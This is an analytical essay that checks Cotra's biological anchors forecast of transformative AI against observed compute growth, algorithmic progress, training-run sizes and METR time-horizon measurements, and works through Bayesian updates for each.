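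More of this error comes from Cotra's choice of source than from her downward adjustment. Hernandez and Brown's figure, a halving every 16 months, is a gain of 1.7 times a year, so using it unchanged would still have left her far below three. On a log scale, the gap between 1.7 and 3 is about 70% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains, while frontier models still had plenty of room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown had also found faster gains for some newer kinds of systems, including some built on the transformer, the design behind current language models.

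The figure of threefold a year is uncertain too. Critics say that Epoch confuses ways of running existing models more efficiently with ways of making larger models better. Crox takes this criticism seriously enough to use 1.5-fold a year in his conservative scenario. He also considers a rate of tenfold or more, if the training methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, turn out to be unusually productive. Some efficiency gains come from tuning a single family of models and don't carry over to the next. The transformer beats older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale, so comparisons between small models would not show its advantage.

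Even a precise measurement of algorithmic progress would not fully refute Cotra's forecast. Epoch can measure the fall in compute needed for abilities that AI systems already have, but Cotra was forecasting the fall for an ability that no system has reached. Her reason for expecting slower progress there may still be right. However, no measurement supports her forecast, and even the critics' estimate of 1.5 times a year is faster than her highest rate.

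### Crossing twelve orders of magnitude

Comparing a training run with the anchors requires its 2020-equivalent compute, which is its compute multiplied by the algorithmic progress made since 2020. Davidson measures a similar quantity from 2022 and calls it "effective compute", which Open Philanthropy defines as software multiplied by physical compute.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the distance from the largest training run of 2020 to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If 2020-equivalent compute grows by the same factor g every year, the time this takes is

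years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

The article contrasts expected growth of 3.6 times a year with observed growth of 10.7 times. The formula gives 21.6 years at the expected rate and 11.7 years at the observed rate.

The figure of 3.6 for the forecast is probably a mistake, most likely the observed growth in raw compute given in place of the forecast. The same article also gives 3.6 for that observed growth, which fits its other numbers, since 3.6 × 3.0 is about 10.7. A forecast of 3.6 doesn't fit Cotra's inputs. After 2025 she has spending and FLOP per dollar each growing 1.32 times a year and algorithms improving 1.2 to 1.4 times, which multiplies to between 2.1 and 2.5. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model, against 12 for the observed growth.

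Growth of 2.5 times a year takes about 30 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude, so the true gap between forecast and observation is about 18 years. Thirty years from 2020 is 2050, which is also Cotra's median date, whereas 21.6 years would lead to about 2042. The match with her median is only approximate, because growth in her model is faster than 2.5 times a year before 2025 and slower once spending reaches its limit.

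Davidson's growth of 2.5 times a year consists of about 1.9 times for raw compute and 1.3 times for algorithms. Correcting them one at a time shows how much each matters:

| Growth in raw compute | Algorithmic progress | Growth in 2020-equivalent compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (forecast) | 1.3 (forecast) | 2.5 | 30 |
| 3.6 (observed) | 1.3 (forecast) | 4.7 | 18 |
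| 1.9 (forecast) | 3.0 (observed) | 5.7 | 16 |
| 3.6 (observed) | 3.0 (observed) | 10.8 | 12 |

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. In the table, that correction still leaves the forecast four years off, and correcting raw compute alone moves the date earlier by nearly as much. He is right about the years up to 2025, when Cotra's forecast of raw compute grew at about the observed rate and only her forecast of algorithmic progress was too slow. Her raw compute forecast will be far off only if raw compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, since she expected a factor of less than two.

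Errors in a growth rate do more damage than most because they compound. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* explains that rough estimates with several steps often work because some of the errors cancel. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, the result is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and the forecaster assumes 1.3, the estimate of 2020-equivalent compute is too low by a factor of 65 after five years and more than 4,000 after ten.

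### What a hit or a miss shows

Cotra's success in forecasting raw compute is evidence that she forecasts AI budgets well, but it is little evidence for the anchors. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* makes this point with the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised Cotra's model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the compute required. It argues that estimating the required compute is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

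With the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly for that probability, defining transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, their median answer was 3.75%. The superforecasters had badly underestimated spending, and correcting that could change the 35% figure a lot. But most of their scepticism was about other things, and the correction alone would not give them a reason to accept a compute requirement taken from biology.

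Only about half of the change in Crox's updated date comes from faster growth in compute and algorithms. The other half comes from a lower compute requirement, which rests on his assumption that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to full automation takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting from the systems of 2024, Crox estimates a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, compared with Davidson's 10^36. He could not have checked the 2.5% figure against records of spending or chip prices, and he admits that it is hard to ground in data.

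Better algorithms have reduced compute needs faster than Cotra expected. This bears somewhat on her method, because it gives some support to Yudkowsky's charge that her compute requirement was predictably too high. But the gains Epoch measures come from improvements to familiar kinds of neural networks, which Cotra's model allows for, rather than from the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought more likely.

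Faster algorithmic progress also changes how much a given training run can reveal about the compute requirement. After five years, one FLOP is equivalent to about eight FLOP in 2020 if algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and to 243 if it triples each year. How far developers have moved along Cotra's distribution is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 30.

Her list of inputs also omits the computation that models use after training. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI to letting models compute for longer while they answer. A commenter there objects that this soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training. Developers are nevertheless building for it. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying computing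 capacity grew 2.6 times. If abilities keep improving while training compute levels off, forecasts based on training compute will have tracked the wrong kind of computation.

### Readings to watch

Growth in the raw compute of the largest training runs is the most useful number to follow. At 3.6 times a year or more, it stays well above Cotra's path. If it stayed below about 1.9 times a year for several years, her forecast for the period after 2025 would begin to look right.

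A slowdown of that size is plausible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion, had been growing 2.2 times a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. With the extra year, a tenfold increase would take 3.9 years, and growth would fall to about 1.8 times a year. Longer lead times would also give investors more reason to wait for the returns on one project before funding the next.

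A stall in spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Crox assumes that each doubling of the researchers and computation devoted to algorithms yields 1.25 doublings in efficiency. The observed threefold annual improvement therefore requires these inputs to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If they grew by only 20% a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.2^1.25, or about 1.3, each year, which is the rate Cotra originally assumed.

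A slowdown in compute growth would make it possible to test Cotra's premise that computation drives progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the observation that OpenAI's research compute, including compute for experiments, and the length of the tasks its models can complete have both grown at a steady rate. While both keep growing, it is hard to tell how much one depends on the other. If growth in compute and task length slowed together, that would support the premise, while continued rapid improvement on a flat compute budget would count against it.

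The level at which spending stalls also matters. Cotra's model caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, or roughly $300 billion today. If spending grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from $400 million in 2025, it would reach that cap in about 2032 instead of the mid-2040s. Crox expects growth to slow before then, because companies are unlikely to spend hundreds of billions on the next generation unless its predecessors seem very close to full automation. He also expects energy to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 FLOP of raw compute.

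If spending on a training run stopped growing at a few billion dollars, that would mean investors had lost confidence long before Cotra's limit applied, and her forecast dates would have to be later. If spending reached the limit and transformative AI had still not arrived, nearly all further progress towards it would have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

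## What follows if compute passes an anchor and transformative AI has not arrived?

Each time developers train a model with more 2020-equivalent compute than before and the economy carries on much as usual, the probability that transformative AI requires only that much compute must fall. This is the only test of Cotra's distribution of compute requirements before transformative AI arrives. By late 2026, training runs have probably passed the lifetime anchor, but they have passed none of the others unless algorithms have improved much faster than Epoch estimates. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, so passing it has hardly changed the rest of her forecast.

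### Removing the probability below a level

Let q be the probability that Cotra's distribution put on requirements below the level that training has reached. If any requirement that low would certainly have led to transformative AI by now, an observer can set q to zero and scale up the rest so that it adds up to 100% again:

new probability of a higher requirement = old probability / (1 − q)

If q was 15%, every remaining probability grows by a factor of 1/0.85, or 1.18. A 5% probability for an order of magnitude becomes 5.9%, and the 10% for "none of these" becomes 11.8%.

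The median requirement rises too. The new median is the point where the old cumulative probability was 57.5%, because half of the remaining 85% lies below it. At about 5% probability per order of magnitude, that is 1.5 orders of magnitude above the old median, so the median rises from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 10^36. On Cotra's trends, this delays the median date by around five years. If 2020-equivalent compute keeps growing more than tenfold a year, the delay is less than eighteen months.

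Cotra gave non-arrival a probability of 85%. If nothing transformative arrives, that result favours a sceptic who ruled out any requirement below the level over Cotra by a likelihood ratio of 1.18. It favours Cotra by a ratio of just over two over someone who put 60% below the level, and so gave non-arrival a probability of only 40%.

### Where training stands

The 15% is only an example, because nobody knows exactly how far along the distribution developers are. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

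Algorithms had improved for five years by then, so the table adjusts the figure using Cotra's rough rate of 1.3 times a year, Epoch's later estimate of three times a year, and a high value of six times a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent FLOP | Anchor medians passed | Cotra's probability below this level | Growth of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
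| 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 2 × 10^27 | Lifetime, but only before her correction | about 3% | 1.03 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 1 × 10^29 | Lifetime | about 10% | 1.11 |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 4 × 10^30 | Lifetime | about 15% | 1.18 |

The probabilities are rough readings from Cotra's forecast. On her trends, 2020-equivalent compute would reach 2 × 10^27 FLOP in about 2026, 10^29 in about 2031 and 4 × 10^30 in about 2035. Her probability of transformative AI by each of those years shows how likely she thought it was that transformative AI would need less compute than that year's level.

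Even if algorithmic efficiency has improved sixfold a year, Grok 4's training compute falls short of the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI's guide to the framework centres that anchor on 10^32, which would make the shortfall a factor of 25. An anchor is a claim about how much compute would be enough for transformative AI, so it fails only if developers use that much compute and get nothing transformative. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the anchor for horizons of seconds as ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but this does not show that the anchor has failed.

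Epoch's list had no larger estimate for any 2026 model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, but doesn't show the size of a single training run. One forum analysis, based on the memory and power of the available chips, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for pretraining Anthropic's Mythos 5 (its initial training on a huge body of text). With six years of algorithmic progress, that comes to 6 × 10^27, 9 × 10^29 or 6 × 10^31 2020-equivalent FLOP, depending on the assumed yearly rate. If the guess is right and algorithms improve sixfold each year, developers have passed the short-horizon anchor as well.

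Estimates for individual models are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure "Speculative" and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A newer model also may not use more training compute than an older one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute in the final training run for GPT-5 than in the one for GPT-4.5, though GPT-6 would probably use more.

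Multiplying the largest run by the average rate of progress also assumes that its developers had the best algorithms, which may not be true. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had made. If Grok 4 is only as capable as Opus 4, its 2020-equivalent compute should be no higher than Opus 4's, which would lower every position in the table by a factor of about three. This correction is small compared with the factor of 2,000 between the slowest and fastest rates.

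Cotra also assumed that better algorithms could reduce the lifetime and short-horizon requirements only about a hundredfold by 2100. Algorithms that improved threefold each year would have reached that limit by 2024. If her limit is right, Grok 4 counts as at most 5 × 10^28 FLOP against these two anchors, however much progress Epoch measures on other tasks. That is still above the lifetime anchor's median, but only 1/200 of the short-horizon anchor's median.

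### Why non-arrival is weak evidence

So far the calculation has assumed that a large enough training run would certainly have led to transformative AI. Let d be the probability that transformative AI would exist by now if the requirement really were below today's level. An observer should then remove only part of the probability:

new probability below the level = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Every higher requirement becomes more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − qd). The table shows the result for a q of 15%.

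| d | New probability below the level | Growth of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.18 |
| 50% | 8% | 1.08 |
| 20% | 12% | 1.03 |

d is probably well below 100%. A company that can suddenly afford ten times more compute may still lack the data, training environments and years of design work that Cotra assumes are available. A finished model also takes time to spread through the economy and visibly affect growth. Developers reached the levels in the earlier table only in 2025, so an observer in 2026 can't conclude much from the lack of a transformation.

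A training run may also use as much compute as an anchor requires but produce a much smaller model than the anchor assumes. The neural-network anchors assume a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and the models of 2026 are probably far smaller. The largest use about 1.3 trillion parameters for each token, according to a guess in the forum analysis. Cotra notes that in a simple network each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the model runs. At three tokens per subjective second, that gives about 8 × 10^12 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what she assumed for a transformative model.

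The compute used to train Grok 4 would not have been enough to train Cotra's larger model. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough for 5 × 10^10 subjective seconds, or about 1,600 years of experience. Her formula requires 6.5 × 10^14 training examples, which would take 13,000 times as long even if each lasted only one second. The conversion to 2020-equivalent compute makes up this shortfall by assuming that a smaller model with newer algorithms can do whatever the larger one would have done. Newer algorithms may reduce the required compute by much less for abilities that no AI system has yet, such as running a scientific project.

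The training task also matters. Cotra expected short-horizon training to produce assistants that book appointments, find citations and catch errors in code. Developers can use a great deal of compute on such models, and find them very profitable, without trying the kind of training that the longer-horizon anchors describe. If transformative AI requires relatively little compute but an unusual training task, many ordinary runs could use enough compute and still not produce it.

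The more training runs reach a compute level without producing transformative AI, the stronger the evidence that the level is not enough. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Suppose that 10^26 FLOP is enough with the algorithms of the day, and that each run has an independent 2% chance of using a method that works. The probability that at least one run succeeds would then be 45% after 30 runs and 98% after 200. The real figures should be lower, because companies copy one another's methods and so repeat one another's mistakes. But if 200 runs produce nothing transformative, an observer can lower the probability that 10^26 FLOP is enough by much more than after the first run.

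Finally, Cotra's 2020 correction had already lowered the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. Companies have since done many training runs in this range. The results support her correction, but subtracting the same probability again would count the evidence twice. This double counting would be greatest if algorithms have improved only 1.3-fold a year, because nearly all the requirements developers have passed since 2020 would then lie in that range.

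### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor, which Cotra trusted least, is the closest to being passed, if it has not been passed already. It starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by the age of 32. Google's language model PaLM exceeded that in 2022, with training compute that Epoch AI puts at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 used 500 times the brain's figure, even with no allowance for better algorithms. A human lifetime's worth of computation is therefore not enough to produce transformative AI when developers use it the way they do now. Cotra never claimed that it would be, since she multiplied the figure by 1,000 before making her correction.

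In a 2022 forum discussion of a DeepMind model, one participant argued for undoing that correction. The correction relied largely on the claims that someone could already have built transformative AI if so little compute were enough, and that machine learning needs far more examples than people do. The participant doubted both because of PaLM, whose abilities seemed so remarkable that a different training setup might have produced a very capable system from the same data and compute. In that case, researchers needed a better algorithm rather than more compute. Models had also become better at picking up a task from a few examples, though Cotra did not count this as efficient learning. In a separate discussion, another commenter favored reducing the correction but not dropping it.

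The argument does weaken the inference from markets. Investors would not have paid for a transformative training run in 2020 if nobody knew how to design one, so the absence of such a run is weak evidence about how much compute it would have taken. But the argument doesn't fit Cotra's compute requirement very well, because she defined it for the algorithms of 2020. If transformative AI needs an algorithm that nobody discovers until 2028, the 2020 requirement was high and later fell fast. This would be a reason to expect faster algorithmic progress, and perhaps an early arrival, but it wouldn't make the lifetime anchor more likely.

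Undoing the correction would affect only about 1.5 percentage points of the whole forecast, because the correction removed about 30% of the probability in a distribution with a weight of 5%. Raising that weight would matter more, and Cotra had kept it low for much the same reason as the correction.

Suppose a reader in 2022 gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 20%, all of it below 10^29 FLOP, and now believes that training has reached that level. Let d be the probability that someone would have built transformative AI by now if the anchor were correct. If d is 50%, the weight falls from 20% to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Cotra's own 5% would fall to just under 3%. The weight falls to zero only if d is 100%.

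### If transformative AI came early

Arrival at a low level of compute would be much stronger evidence than non-arrival. Suppose transformative AI appeared at 2 × 10^27 2020-equivalent FLOP, which is below the corrected median of every anchor. Cotra gave requirements that low a probability of about 3%. If a rival forecaster gave them 45%, arrival would favor the rival by a likelihood ratio of 15, whereas non-arrival at the same level can count against Cotra by a ratio of at most 1.03. A reader who started with 3:1 odds in favor of the framework would end with 5:1 odds in favor of the rival. Such a result would suggest a machine needs far less training than any of the biological comparisons implied.

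It would be hard to agree on how much 2020-equivalent compute the run used. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2027 would use about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. If it produced transformative AI, the 2020-equivalent requirement would be 8 × 10^28, 3 × 10^31 or 3 × 10^33 FLOP, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress over those seven years. These figures are well below the short-horizon anchor, a little above it, and at the genome anchor, respectively. A defender of the framework could pick the rate afterwards that made the anchors look best. An early arrival could therefore serve as a test only if both sides agreed beforehand on how to measure algorithmic progress.

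### The levels ahead

The two levels to watch are 10^31 FLOP, the median of the short-horizon anchor, and 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra puts about 17% of her probability below 10^31 and about half below 3 × 10^34. If developers passed 3 × 10^34 FLOP without producing a transformative model, and would certainly have produced one had the requirement been lower, the probability of each higher requirement would double.

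The dates depend on raw compute as well as algorithms. The next table compares Epoch's fivefold growth, starting from Grok 4, with a slower path from the forum analysis that included the guess about Mythos 5. That analysis projects a largest run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2031. After 2031, the table extends the slower path at its 2028–2031 growth rate.

| Algorithmic progress per year | 10^31 FLOP, fivefold growth | 10^31 FLOP, slower path | 3 × 10^34 FLOP, fivefold growth | 3 × 10^34 FLOP, slower path |
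|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 3 times | 2027 | 2027 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 6 times | already passed | already passed | 2028 | 2028 |

The 2034 date is unrealistic because nine years of fivefold annual growth would take a single run to nearly 10^33 raw FLOP, and Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at about 10^29. Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress would also delay the higher level. She let the medium-horizon requirement fall at most a thousandfold, so developers would need a run of 3 × 10^31 raw FLOP, which the slower path reaches in about 2037.

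With threefold progress and no such limit, developers cross the range between the two medians from 2027 to about 2031. Cotra originally gave that range a third of her probability, which rises to about 40% if transformative AI has not arrived by 2027. No earlier four-year period tests her distribution as strongly. If those years pass without transformative AI and d is 100%, the evidence favours a sceptic who expected none by a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. If d is 50%, the ratio is only 1.25.

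## Do longer tasks and faster learning test its assumptions about training?

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2020, which is modest evidence that transformative AI needs less compute than Cotra's middle estimates. They have also become better at learning unfamiliar games, but this does not yet contradict her assumptions. Both developments are relevant to effective horizon length, the number she was least sure of. The three neural-network anchors assume the same model size, and their median requirements range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP mainly because they assume training examples of different lengths.

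### How the horizon multiplies the requirement

Training improves a model through many small changes to its parameters. Effective horizon length is the subjective time a model must run, on average, to show whether one of these changes made it better or worse. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027), quotes Cotra's list of things that lengthen it: consequences that take a long time to appear or depend heavily on chance, rewards that are rare or misleading, and important situations that hardly ever come up.

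The horizon depends on the training task, not on the model. The same network may be trained with a horizon of a second to predict text and with a horizon of many hours to manage a project.

In Cotra's formula, training the brain-sized model takes F × K·P^α, or about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP, for each second of horizon. A horizon a thousand times longer therefore requires a thousand times as much compute.

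| Anchor | Midpoint of the horizon range | Formula at the midpoint (FLOP) | Median in Cotra's report (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

A task can last much longer than its effective horizon. Cotra's example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota. A game takes about 20 minutes, but the program played strongly after training with a horizon of about two minutes. Its fast combat tactics made up for a mediocre strategy over the whole game.

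Training usually mixes examples of different lengths, and the effective horizon is their average length. If 1% of the examples last a year and the rest last a second, the average is 3.65 days, which falls in the medium range. But long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. In an artificial case that Cotra describes, a program needs many short examples to learn to control a complicated body, but only a few long ones to learn that walking left eventually earns a reward. If one example in a million lasts 10,000 seconds and the rest last one second, the average is 1.01 seconds.

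### METR's time horizon

METR instead measures the length of tasks that a trained model can complete. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and defines each task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The model may take far less time than the person, and its time horizon does not show how long its training examples were.

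The time horizon isn't a direct measure of planning ability either. According to AI Futures Project, the people in METR's original study had a time horizon of only about an hour by the formal definition, because many gave up on long tasks they had little reason to finish. People usually do better on a hard task when they spend more time on it, but the models METR tested stopped improving.

The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

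| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The latest values are much less certain than the early ones. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would take. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability.

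METR (2026) had already added longer tasks in January, in a version of the test called Time Horizon 1.1, but that version reached its limit within months. When the figure for Mythos Preview came out in May, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reported METR's warning that measurements at that level were noisy. METR also warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

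METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The value for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Faisal also reports that the best models' time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

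Progress has been faster than most extrapolations. In 2025, METR's long-run estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, which AI Futures Project calculated would lead to week-long tasks in 2030. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra reached that upper figure in the autumn, though on a different set of tasks. Cotra based her prediction on METR's trend and did not use the biological anchors.

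METR once suggested that a reasonable time horizon for economically transformative AI is one month of work, or 167 hours, which is about how long a new employee typically needs to learn a job and begin producing value. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months from a 40-hour week, it would reach 167 hours in the first half of 2027. But nobody knows whether 167 hours is the right threshold. One AI Futures forecaster gave a range that extended to 1,200 years for the time horizon needed to match the best human programmers, because he was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real work.

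### Do long tasks rule out the short-horizon anchor?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses METR's results to judge all three neural-network anchors. It rejects the "seconds" anchor because models can already do longer tasks. It also doubts that transformative AI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter parts. An AI company can keep a project going even if its average employee leaves within a year. The article cites the AI Futures team's guess that AI will need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously improve itself. If that guess is right, all three anchors are wrong by at least a factor of ten.

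This argument depends on confusing the length of a task with the length of a training example. The short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that a brain-sized model trained on examples of up to 17 minutes will transform the economy, not that a model able to do 30-second tasks will. If training on short examples produced a model with a time horizon of months, that would support the anchor that the article rejects.

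The point about dividing projects is stronger, and it counts mainly against the long-horizon anchor. Cotra similarly suggested in 2020 that developers could chain short pieces of reasoning together. Some jobs also divide naturally into episodes. A venture capitalist, for instance, can assess one company at a time, and a model that did this very well would be valuable even if it couldn't maintain a professional relationship for years.

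### Did short training produce long-task ability?

METR's results could instead mean that developers trained models mostly on short examples and got models that can do long tasks. Skills would then carry over well from short tasks to long ones, as the short-horizon anchor requires, and that would be a reason to move probability from the higher anchors to the lower ones.

Cotra's formula allows a rough check. For a model with a trillion parameters that performs two FLOP per parameter for each token and processes three tokens per subjective second, the formula gives about 4 × 10^25 training FLOP for each second of horizon. If the model had to train on full-length twelve-hour tasks, it would need 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough for a horizon of only 12 seconds, or about 50 minutes if algorithms had improved threefold a year for five years.

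If Opus 4.6 is about that size and took no more compute than Grok 4, its effective horizon was probably much shorter than twelve hours. But a model with a tenth of the parameters would need about one-sixtieth as much compute per second of horizon, so the same adjusted budget would cover twelve-hour examples. Either the training examples were short or the model was far smaller than a brain, and both possibilities suggest a lower compute requirement, at least for these tasks.

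The type of task matters because Cotra's framework allowed for good programming models trained at short horizons even if transformative AI needed long ones. She expected in 2020 that developers could train them with quick signals, such as whether the code runs and passes tests. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while people at work often have to figure out what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

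METR's November update included tasks of that harder kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

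The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in data from inside AI companies. He compares the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time with extrapolations from METR's chart. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Part of the difference in task length comes from the stricter 80% standard. GPT-4, for example, could do four-minute tasks half the time but only one-minute tasks 80% of the time. The stricter standard doesn't by itself explain the slower growth.

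People who believe in long horizons should expect models to do well where feedback is fast and badly where it is slow. People who favour the short-horizon anchor can explain this pattern by saying that present models are still much smaller than a brain and that developers have focused mostly on programming. If the pattern had a probability of 90% under the long-horizon view and 60% under the short-horizon view, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 in favour of long horizons. That would offset some of the support that long software tasks give to the lower anchors.

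### What reinforcement-learning compute could decide

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model according to how well it does a task. Since 2024 they have increasingly used this method to train models that take many actions in a row. In the passage that AI Futures Project quotes, METR suggested in 2025 that this training might explain why time horizons had begun to grow faster. If so, the examples behind the recent gains may not have been short. At three tokens per subjective second, a 100,000-token attempt lasts about nine subjective hours. If the model is rewarded only at the end, the horizon of that attempt could be in the medium range.

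The share of training compute that goes to such attempts shows how much they raise the average horizon of the whole run. Suppose text prediction supplies nearly all the examples, at about one second each, and reinforcement learning supplies a small number of long ones. If s is the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, then

effective horizon ≈ 1 second / (1 − s)

| Share of compute for reinforcement learning | Effective horizon |
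|---|---|
| 50% | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 10 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1,000 seconds, the top of the short range |
| 99.997% | About 9 hours, near the midpoint of the medium range |

Even if developers spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on text, the run would stay near the bottom of the short range. Each long attempt would use a lot of compute, but there would be too few of them to raise the average much.

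How fast reinforcement learning's share of compute grows as tasks get longer would therefore be more informative than its present level. Suppose reinforcement learning now takes half of a run's compute and gives a time horizon of twelve hours, and that each doubling of the time horizon requires twice as much reinforcement learning. A time horizon of one work year, about 2,000 hours, would then take 167 times as much reinforcement learning. The whole run would use 84 times as much compute, and its effective horizon would still be under three minutes, which would favour the short-horizon anchor. If each doubling instead took ten times as much reinforcement learning, the effective horizon would reach about 17 minutes after three doublings and the long-horizon range after six.

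A developer could test the same question more directly by training two copies of a model with equal compute, rewarding one only on tasks that take people less than ten minutes and the other on tasks of up to a day. If the two copies did equally well on week-long tasks, that would suggest that skills carry over from short training tasks to long work. If the copy trained on short tasks failed at tasks much longer than ten minutes, the medium- and long-horizon anchors would become more plausible. For the results to be of much use in forecasting transformative AI, the tasks would have to include work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction, as well as programming.

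### The price of learning a video game

Cotra's one near-term prediction was that low-compute meta-learning would not appear, and in 2022 she judged that it had not. Meta-learning means training a model to learn new skills quickly. Ordinary training is very inefficient at teaching a skill. OpenAI Five, for example, played the equivalent of 7,000 years of Dota, while professional players usually train for a few years.

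Her 2020 report contains a calculation that gives "cheap" a rough meaning. She estimated the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. A person needs hours to play a new game well, so she assumed an effective horizon of one hour. She also assumed a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second:

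3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

(The printed formula uses 10^11 parameters, which would give 4 × 10^26, but her result matches the smaller number.) At her 2020 price, the run would have cost about $200 million, and she was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a skill with little commercial value.

The genome anchor implied a much cheaper run. If the number of training examples depended on the size of a mouse's genome, which is about the same as a human's, the run would have needed only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning without getting such a result, and Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

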